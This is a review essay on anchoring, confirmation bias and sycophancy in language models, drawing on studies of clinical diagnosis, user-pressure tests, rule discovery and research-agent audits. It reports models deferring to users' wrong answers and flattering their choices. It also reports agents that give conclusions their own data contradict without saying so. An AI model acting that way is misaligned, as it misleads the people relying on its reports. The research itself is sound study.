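Doctors rarely get all the facts at once, so medical cases presented in stages are a natural way to test for anchoring. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the final genetic tests. In each round, the model could request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan.

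Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6 per cent) were still not fully right in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues call this pronounced anchoring. But 58 per cent of all final diagnoses were not fully right, including many that had started out correct. If the first diagnosis had no influence on the last, about 58 per cent of those 323 would still not have been fully right at the end. The actual rate was only about 7 percentage points higher, and some of that difference must come from cases that are hard, and models that are weak, in every round.

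The models were also rarely stuck on the wrong disease. In one case, they correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the last. But the final answer also had to include the genetic subtype and risk category, so 26 of the 29 models that were right at first count as having got worse. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models anchored on a level of precision, because they kept naming the broad disease when the new evidence allowed a more exact answer.

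That description is accurate, but there are simpler explanations than attachment to an early answer. The standard for a correct diagnosis became stricter in each round, so a model could give the same diagnosis and score lower. The models also requested less of the available information, about 57 per cent in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, and a model can't report the result of a genetic test it never ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated 1,008 passages of the models' written reasoning and found errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 8.8 per cent of them.

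### Two conditions and one opening

When a patient has two diseases, a model may overlook the one mentioned second. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions. To test the effect of the opening, they created patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening with symptoms of a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that came first about twice as often as the other.

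The same patients appear in both orders, so the difference is a real order effect and can't come from one disease being easier to recognise. However, the opening came from the patient, before the model had given any diagnosis. It also gave the model symptoms of the first condition from the start, while the model had to ask the right questions to learn about the second. A model that read the evidence fairly but asked too few questions would show the same pattern.

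A further test supports this explanation. When the opening included two symptoms that both conditions share, GPT-5.6 found the second condition 51 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent, and found the first about as often as before. So the model could recognise the second condition when it had evidence pointing there. Forcing it to continue to 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

GPT-5.6 also did poorly without a conversation on one of the two sources of cases. When it got the complete record at once, it named exactly the right pair of conditions for only 10 per cent of two-condition patients, compared with 6 per cent when it had to ask questions. A simple statistical classifier could recover at least 79 per cent of the sets of conditions from the same records.

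### Psychiatric notes, one section at a time

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) used 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania to compare how nine models diagnosed patients when reading a whole note or one section at a time. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms on admission. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified. Models reading one section at a time could diagnose, ask for more information or decline to answer.

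Diagnoses were less accurate when the notes came in sections, because the models answered too soon. Without instructions to be careful, they usually diagnosed before the psychiatrists thought there was enough information, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. When only the first section was available and more information was needed, GPT-5.4 asked for it about a quarter of the time. Anchoring on first impressions can't have caused the drop in accuracy, because each case ended once the model gave a diagnosis, so it saw no later sections. Showing the models the rest of the note and asking again could test how they would read those sections.

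### Most yielding happens at the first push

Chatbots sometimes apologise and change their answers, which can seem inconsistent with anchoring. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models give way to users. Eight models answered 200 questions with reasoning mode off. In each conversation, the user then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. For questions with a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

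By the last turn, the models had adopted the pushed answer in 2,453 of 18,631 conversations, about 13 per cent. In 84.0 per cent of these cases the model switched at the first push, in 9.3 per cent at the second and in 6.6 per cent at the third. The model therefore switched at the first push in about 11 per cent of all conversations, and at each later push in about 1 per cent of those that remained.

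Later pushes would succeed less often even if defending an answer did nothing to strengthen it, because some answers are much easier to dislodge than others and the first push removes most of the easy ones. The kind of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition led to adoption 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for appeals to emotion and 12.9 per cent for fallacious arguments.

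What mattered most was the question. This table shows how often the models ended up endorsing the pushed answer:

| Type of question | Adopted the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Facts the model can look up in memory | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the pushed answer | 6.4% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where 4 to 16 clues are needed | 29.7% |
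| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues then distinguished two ways that models yielded to users on the harder puzzles. When a model could reliably solve a puzzle, it gave up its answer in only 3.5 per cent of conversations, which they call a *flip*. When it couldn't, it accepted the user's answer in 35.5 per cent, which they call *deference*. So in most cases where a model seems to abandon its knowledge, it had no sound answer to begin with.

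Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also ran at maximum reasoning, and neither adopted any wrong answers on the puzzles or equations. The raw figures somewhat overstate Claude's improvement, because some of its replies on the largest problems ran out of space and were left out of the comparison. Its adoption rate on the harder puzzles fell by 19.2 points in the raw figures, but by only 7.8 points among conversations that the researchers could observe in both settings.

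### How one model can do both

These results suggest how a model could ignore a fact that refutes its answer and then drop the same answer when a user objects. In Sadhu and colleagues' logic conversations, the model had to work out what each new fact implied. If it couldn't, its old "yes" was still the most obvious answer. A user who objects usually supplies an alternative, which the model can adopt without working anything out.

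So the inability to check what follows from the evidence could produce both stubbornness in one setting and compliance in the other. If so, extended reasoning should reduce both. It reduced stubbornness in Qwen3-32B in the logic conversations, and compliance in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna under pressure. These are different models doing different tasks, so the explanation is plausible but far from established. It also depends on the overweighting of opposing advice that Kumaran and colleagues found, because a model that can't check a claim could still reject it.

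Personal choices need a different explanation because there is nothing to check. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's choice about 90 per cent of the time with or without extended reasoning. Yang and colleagues compare the two cases to two kinds of conformity described in research on humans, following others because they may be right and following them to fit in. Models trained to please people may do something like the second when no fact or rule contradicts the user.

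### Why an order effect isn't enough

The order of the evidence makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian observer, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. An order effect like the one in GPT-5.6's consultations therefore shows that the model did not update as an ideal Bayesian would, but it doesn't show that the model read later evidence as support for its first view.

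Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for A and sees two equally strong findings, one for A with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one against A with a ratio of 1/3. The findings should cancel out. If the model gives whichever finding comes second half its proper weight in log-odds, it will end with a probability of 0.63 for A when the finding for A comes first and 0.37 when it comes second. The final probability favours the first finding in both cases, even though the model always updates in the correct direction on the second.

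Adding an uninformative third finding would distinguish neglect of later evidence from confirmatory reading. A model that merely neglects later evidence would stay at 0.63, because the finding gives it no reason to change its confidence anyway. If the model instead read the finding as confirmation, it would become more confident in A. None of the staged medical studies includes this step, and in most of them the later information was clearly relevant.

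Li and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the model's own answers, because they replay conversations with only the model's replies removed. But the user's messages contained clear requirements, so we can't infer from the small improvement they found how an earlier answer would affect the model's reading of an inconclusive message.

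## How research agents choose tests and use results

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided which evidence the model would see. A research agent picks its own searches or experiments and decides which results to build on, so it can read every result correctly and still end up with a wrong answer that looks well supported.

A research agent can become too confident in a hypothesis by running only tests that the hypothesis will pass, or by leaving contrary results out of its conclusion. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on hypothesis A and gets two results for A, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and two against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. The four results cancel out, so the odds should stay even. If the agent judges all four correctly but bases its conclusion only on the two that favor A, its odds on A become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

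### Guessing a rule from number triples

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in 1960 to study how people choose tests. He told 29 people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. An experimenter said whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Six people named the rule correctly at their first attempt. On average, they had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first attempt was wrong.

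Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave language models a version of this task with 16 different rules. In each of 80 games, the model first saw one triple that fitted the hidden rule. In each of the 45 rounds that followed, it guessed the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether that triple fitted. It got no feedback on its guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

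In one of their examples, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes both times, and keeps its guess. This table adds two other triples it could have tried:

| Triple | Guess: second and third equal | True rule: all even | Answer | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
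| 2, 4, 4 | fits | fits | yes | survives |
| 4, 6, 6 | fits | fits | yes | survives |
| 2, 4, 6 | doesn't fit | fits | yes | refuted |
| 3, 5, 5 | fits | doesn't fit | no | refuted |

The model's own two tests couldn't distinguish its guess from the true rule, because a yes was certain under both. Even an ideal Bayesian observer could become more confident in the wrong guess here. Suppose the observer also considers a third rule, that the numbers never increase, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. The yes for 2, 4, 4 rules out the third rule, so the probabilities of the wrong guess and the true rule both correctly rise to 1/2. They should stay there after the yes for 4, 6, 6 and after any further triples of this kind.

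Jhaveri and colleagues call a test *compatible* if the triple fits the model's current guess and *incompatible* if it doesn't. They measure confirmation bias by dividing the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, so a lower ratio means more bias. The last row of the table shows a weakness in this measure, which the psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out for the human version. The triple 3, 5, 5 counts as compatible because it fits the guess, but it refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes such refutations rarer. But their test rules include some narrow ones, such as "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers".

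### Two prompts from psychology

The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods that help people with this task. *Think-in-Opposites* instructs the model to pick one feature of an example, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. *Dual-Goal* instructs the model to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that breaks the first rule is an example of the second rather than a failure.

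They tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning mode, and count these as eleven:

| Model | Success, basic prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal | Ratio, basic prompt | Ratio, Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning mode* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
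| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| *With reasoning mode* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

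With the basic prompt, success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and the prompts raised the highest rate to 78 per cent. Every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. In reasoning mode, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42 per cent to about 56 per cent. Without reasoning mode, the Think-in-Opposites prompt helped a little and the Dual-Goal prompt did slight harm.

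Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but one-sided testing explains only part of their failures. All three Qwen3 models did better with reasoning mode on, even though their tests became more one-sided. QwQ-32B gained 9 percentage points from Think-in-Opposites while its ratio barely changed. GPT-4o's successes with the basic prompt all came from its first guess, before it had tested anything.

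A further check suggests that models often fail because they don't think of the right rule. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of the possible rules and told them each was equally likely. With the basic prompt, the models found the right one in 69 to 79 per cent of games, although they had only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but one model's success rate didn't change and the other's rose by only 2 points. Jhaveri and colleagues think the task had become too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

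### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be supplied every time, so the researchers also tried to train the habit into the model by *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate model-generated output. They collected 72,000 test turns from models using the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a model to produce the same turns, including the reasoning, when given only the basic prompt. In some versions the model learned from its own prompted output, and in others a small model learned from a larger one.

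| Model | Trained on output from | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, basic prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | no training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

On rules the models had not trained on, the training worked about as well as the prompt. The gain for Qwen3-8B trained on its own output narrowly missed statistical significance. Imitating the larger model's ordinary play doubled Qwen3-8B's success without significantly changing its ratio, so the small model must have learned something besides trying to disprove its own guesses.

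To find out whether the habit carries over to another task, Jhaveri and colleagues used the *Blicket test*, which psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. Training on number triples raised Qwen3-32B's success on this test from 57 to 77 per cent and its ratio from 0.54 to 0.88. The untrained model reached 86 per cent when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt adapted to the Blicket test. Training Qwen3-8B on its own output raised its success only from 32 to 34 per cent.

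The pattern was reversed on competition mathematics. Each model could try again up to five times after learning that its answer was wrong. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent of one set of problems, up from 33 per cent, while Qwen3-32B's gains were too small to be significant. Because the feedback was unambiguous, this result doesn't show that the training would change how a model reads an inconclusive report.

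An agent can also waste tests while comparing several hypotheses. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol chose measurements to discover an equation. The equation's curve had a narrow peak in an unmeasured region. Both agents measured that region less often than a random search did. One of them mostly measured where its candidate equations gave different predictions, which is standard advice for designing experiments. It missed the peak in every trial. All its candidates were wrong in the same place, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error.

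### Finding contrary evidence and acting on it

When an agent searches documents, researchers can see where contrary evidence gets lost. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so models couldn't answer from memory. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. They recorded whether the agent's searches returned a document supporting the right answer, whether the agent opened it, and the agent's final answer.

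The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of their searches that returned the contrary documents also fell, by 55.5 and 41 points, so these agents mostly stopped finding the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy even though their searches returned contrary documents about as often as before. They must have left these documents unopened or answered wrongly after opening them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. The suggestion came from the user, so deference may account for some of these losses.

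A second experiment put a document supporting the wrong answer at the top of the first page of results. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did so in 43 per cent of the trials where it left that document unopened. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time even after opening the document supporting the right one. Getting an agent to look at contrary evidence may therefore help one model but do little for another. Xiao and Yu also found that instructions could lead agents to open more contrary documents but reduce their accuracy.

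### An audit of scientific agents

The most quoted figures on unused evidence come from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They analysed a sample of the *traces*, which are records of what an agent wrote, did and observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in these traces with a category, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and marked which steps drew on which others.

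In 68 per cent of traces the agent left evidence unused, and in 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis it never tested. It revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent of traces, and it ran several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

The 68 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a trace counts if the pattern occurs in it even once. An agent that overlooked just 5 per cent of its results at random would leave at least one unused in 68 per cent of traces with 22 results. The labelling rules also push the figure up, because every tool message counted as evidence, even a routine list of files, and the labelling model had instructions to omit uncertain links. This may be why the rate was higher in tasks that follow a set procedure (82 per cent) than in those that require testing hypotheses (60 per cent). Claude had a rate of 81 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B only 35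 per cent, although Claude was the most successful of the three. Claude also made more tool calls, so it had more results to overlook.

The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those where no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored refutations in the other 74 per cent. It is better compared with the share of traces where the agent left a contradiction unresolved. For Claude, 41 per cent of traces contained a revision after a refutation and 23 per cent contained an unresolved contradiction. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent.

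It also matters that Claude, one of the three models under audit, did the labelling. Human experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. This supports the labels Claude gave, but people reviewing existing labels may not notice a missing link, and a result counts as unused when links are missing.

Individual traces are more convincing than the percentages. In one, Claude suspected that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that ester's spectrum and saw that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, whereas the real spectrum showed three. Claude read this result correctly, writing "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are only approximate.

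Other studies describe similar cases. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) had an agent infer laws of motion from data that followed slightly altered physics. In one run, the agent estimated the exponent in a law of drag at about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but reported the familiar linear law (an exponent of 1) because it was simpler. The linear law still predicted new data well enough to pass the test, so the choice wasn't absurd. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an agent that was looking for a way to tell particles apart. The agent rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted in its instructions, then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables refuted. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), people read 64 submissions from research agents and found that the agents repeatedly accepted results despite contradictory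 evidence.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

Reading an agent's trace can't show whether its answer depended on the data, because an agent can describe a careful analysis and still answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by editing the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about published studies of single cells, each with the data files from the study. They removed the evidence for the right answer in one version of the files and reversed it in another, so that it supported a different option. Each run started fresh, so the agent never saw an answer from another version.

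One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the files, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". All 16 runs, across several models, answered PECAM1. When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7, 11 of the 16 runs still answered PECAM1.

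Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent with no data at all. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data were inconclusive, and in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence pointed the other way, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

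The answer format explains much of the first result. The agents had to choose one of the listed options, and someone who knows that the other three genes mark other kinds of cell can sensibly pick PECAM1 by elimination. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the agents chose it in 57 per cent of runs with missing evidence and never with intact data. The score for the original answer on the files with missing evidence fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The new option made less difference with reversed evidence, where the agents chose it in only 6 per cent of runs. This is reasonable because the data did support an answer.

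### Whether distrusting the data is reasonable

A model can reasonably keep its answer when the data have been reversed to contradict it. In another question, Zhang and Li edited the files so that RHO, a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells, seemed most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods", as a biologist might well have done.

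Bayes's rule can justify this choice. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that RHO belongs to rods, and one file in a hundred has a labelling error that would make RHO look like a cone gene. A file that points to cones then has a likelihood ratio of about 99 in favour of cones. The odds on rods fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the agent should still answer "rods", but its confidence should drop to 91 per cent. The choice is even easier to defend when the question is about which gene researchers used in a published study, because altering a copy of the data doesn't change what the study found.

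Zhang and Li accept that scientists may distrust data that contradict known biology. But they point out that most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the reversal only slightly more often, in 67 per cent of runs, when it looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Zhang and Li also object that agents suspected errors only in data that contradicted the expected answer. This objection is weaker, because a surprising result is more likely to be an error. Noor and Yang's student loses trust in an adviser for the same reason.

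On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, so that the Claude agents couldn't use what they knew about the genes. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, but their accuracy with data hardly changed. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. So they could analyse the reversed data, and their knowledge of the genes had been overriding it. This doesn't settle whether they were wrong to rely on that knowledge, since a rational agent would also trust the data more when it knew nothing about the genes. The clearest fault is that many runs gave an answer the data contradicted without mentioning the contradiction.

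### Reading, collecting or using

In the rule-discovery study, Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the bias they found to how models select evidence, not how they interpret it, and a yes-or-no answer leaves little to interpret. The GPT-5.6 agents that stopped finding contrary documents also had trouble collecting evidence.

Three of these findings concern how agents use results. Agents in the audit left some results unused, some answers stayed the same after the evidence for them was lost, and the gene-network agents usually ran an experiment that could identify the fault and then named the wrong one. When an agent opens the right document but answers wrongly, as MiniMax M2.5 did, we can't tell from its final answer whether it misread the document or understood it and gave it too little weight.

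The reversed files come closest to testing how agents read evidence, because some agents interpreted a clear result as an error in the data. But those agents were discounting contrary evidence, and they had no earlier answer in view, only what they had learned in training. None of these studies varied an agent's earlier answer and then measured how it read the same ambiguous result, so an agent could show every failure described here without reading such a result as confirming its earlier answer.

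## Remedies when the model is in use

People who use a model can try to prevent confirmatory reading without retraining it. They can remove the earlier answer from the model's input, prompt the model to question that answer, or change the steps it follows before answering. Removing the answer has the strongest argument for it, because an answer that isn't in the input can't affect how the model reads new evidence. The other two remedies leave the answer in place and rely on the model to discount it. The evidence for all three is indirect, because researchers have mostly measured accuracy, the quality of replies or other biases, rather than how a model that has already answered reads ambiguous evidence.

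### Hiding or summarising earlier answers

An application can delete the model's replies from the transcript and keep the user's messages. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude quiz, hiding the first answer removed Gemma 3 12B's overconfidence after blank advice, but the model also changed its answer much more often after opposing advice.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether deleting parts of a conversation's history makes a model's later replies worse. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages in real conversations between people and chatbots, with different parts deleted. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full transcript.

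| What the model saw before the current message | Quality compared with the full transcript |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | often better |
| Only the latest exchange | often about the same |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | slightly worse |
| Nothing | much worse |

Deleting the conversation history often does little harm, because about 36 per cent of messages made sense on their own. Others can't be understood without it, such as a complaint that the second reference in a list doesn't work.

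The summaries' success is less relevant to confirmatory reading than it looks, because a one-sentence summary of a diagnosis will usually include the diagnosis. To remove the model's commitment to that diagnosis, a summary has to keep the findings and leave out the conclusion. Huang and colleagues didn't test summaries of this kind.

They also estimated how often earlier replies do harm. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, they classified 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier one. In one example, a user asked a model to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their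 length. But the unrelated text was encyclopedia passages or random code, so a judge looking for carried-over material could hardly have found any.

A developer with access to a model's internals could remove Armstrong's commitment direction without changing the transcript, but nobody has tested whether this makes the model less likely to read ambiguous evidence as confirming its earlier answers.

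### Why telling a model to ignore something isn't enough

A simpler approach is to leave the answer in the transcript and tell the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions to disregard race and gender. They gave two models yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the same model's answer when the person's race and gender were left out. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, so a model that completely ignored race and gender would score 0.

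| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but all of them moved individual answers further from the blind ones. To follow such an instruction, a model has to work out what it would have answered if its input had been different, and these models did that badly. Some of the added distance may have nothing to do with race or gender, because an extra instruction can shift answers by itself. Both models became more inclined to say yes when told to ignore race and gender. Adding the same instruction to the blind version would show how much of the distance comes from the wording.

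A fresh copy of the model doesn't have to simulate ignorance of information that is left out of its input. Christian and Mazor gave two models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy. When the researchers redacted the case properly and supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect.

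The models were less reliable when they had to do the redacting themselves. They used the tool in at most 35 per cent of cases, and when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its prompts to the copy. A prompt could reveal the first answer in the same way, for example by asking the copy whether a report "confirms" a diagnosis.

Christian and Mazor's second experiment used material closer to ambiguous evidence. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about cleaning, each with two accounts of the same facts. GPT-4.1's log-odds for a given side were 9.34 higher on average when that side belonged to the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected, with a bias of 5.94 against the user. A fresh copy that saw the two sides labelled with random letters couldn't favour the user, but GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 per cent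 of the time when it suited the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. An application that needs a blind reading should therefore use the copy's answer without letting the original model decide whether to accept it.

The researchers varied the person's race and gender and which side the user was on, but never the model's earlier answer. Their results therefore provide support only by analogy for using fresh readers to counter confirmatory reading.

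### One laboratory report, with and without a fresh reader

Suppose a model has diagnosed disease A with a probability of 0.75, and the only alternative is B. The user then pastes in a report of a slightly raised blood marker, which occurs in 30 per cent of patients with A and 30 per cent of patients with B. The report does not help distinguish A from B, so the probability should stay at 0.75.

Without a fresh reader, the model reads the report with its own diagnosis above it. If this leads it to call the result "consistent with A" and treat it as mild evidence for A, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, its confidence in A rises to 0.82.

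A fresh reader is a new copy of the model that hasn't seen the first answer. The application sends it the report and the names of both diseases, and prompts it to estimate how common such a result is in each disease. If both estimates are 30 per cent, their ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability stays at 0.75.

If the application sends the copy the patient's symptoms along with the report and asks for a diagnosis, the copy may also give A a probability of 0.75. If the application treats this as independent evidence, it counts the symptoms twice and ends at 0.90. It should either replace the first answer with the second or ask the copy only about the report.

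Deleting turns can also lose information. For example, the 3 to 1 odds might have come from a scan that the model looked up and described only in its own reply. A copy that diagnoses the patient without that reply would start from even odds and end at 0.50. The application has to give the copy the scan result but not the conclusion the model drew from it.

A fresh reader also can't fix a misreading that the earlier answer didn't cause. If the model takes a raised marker as a sign of A regardless of its earlier answer, a new copy will make the same mistake. This is a serious limitation, because models with no assigned hypothesis recognised at most 53 per cent of uninformative results in a study by Gogleva and colleagues.

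Their comparison of live agents with fresh readers used the same 43 simulated organisms for both. The seven models named the right fault 9 to 58 per cent of the time when they ran the experiments themselves, and 37 to 77 per cent of the time when they read a finished record. But nearly all the records came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the weaker models' gains may partly reflect better experiments than they would have run themselves.

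### Fresh reviewers who see the answer

Many people instead paste finished work into a second session and ask for a review. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

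| Reviewer | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but did not clearly beat a first review there. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over both. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the first review because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. Without that run, the difference between the fresh session and the first review (28.6 versus 27.1) could easily be chance.

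The study measured only how well the reviewers detected errors, and the errors weren't the model's own. This kind of review hides who reached the conclusions, but the reviewer still sees them in the finished work.

### Asking the model to doubt itself

Psychologists have found that people often judge better after considering why they might be wrong. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, asked ChatGPT-4o "could you be wrong?" after it had answered. One answer described the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people choose less often or less happily when they have more options, but omitted a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero. The reply to the follow-up question included failed replications. In other cases, the replies identified stereotypes in a word-matching answer and noted that a disease discussed earlier was probably fictional.

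These demonstrations show that the model could produce relevant criticism that it had left out of its first answer. But the first answer was faulty or incomplete in all three cases, and Hills reports no accuracy scores. A model that replied "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would also have done well. If a model expresses the same doubt whether its answer is right or wrong, that doubt shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the answer.

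He and colleagues gave models a standing instruction to consider that they might be wrong and to be very cautious about reinforcing their beliefs. The models received no new evidence in this test. The instruction barely changed the average Martingale Score, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 without it. On forecasting questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, the average fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of that drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4o's score rose. The researchers suggest that training may already have given models most of the benefit of such a prompt.

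A model that reviews its own answers can also reject correct ones. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad maths problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise the rejected ones. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 85 per cent of its wrong answers but also 35 per cent of its right ones. When gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, it rejected 56 per cent of the wrong answers and only 2 per cent of the right ones.

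By these rates, Gemini was about 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For gpt-oss-20b this likelihood ratio was about 29, but that figure rests on a single mistaken rejection, and Tanveer counted the model's unreadable reviews as acceptances. Accuracy rose to 64 per cent with the outside reviewer and to 58 per cent with self-review, though the self-review gain could be due to chance.

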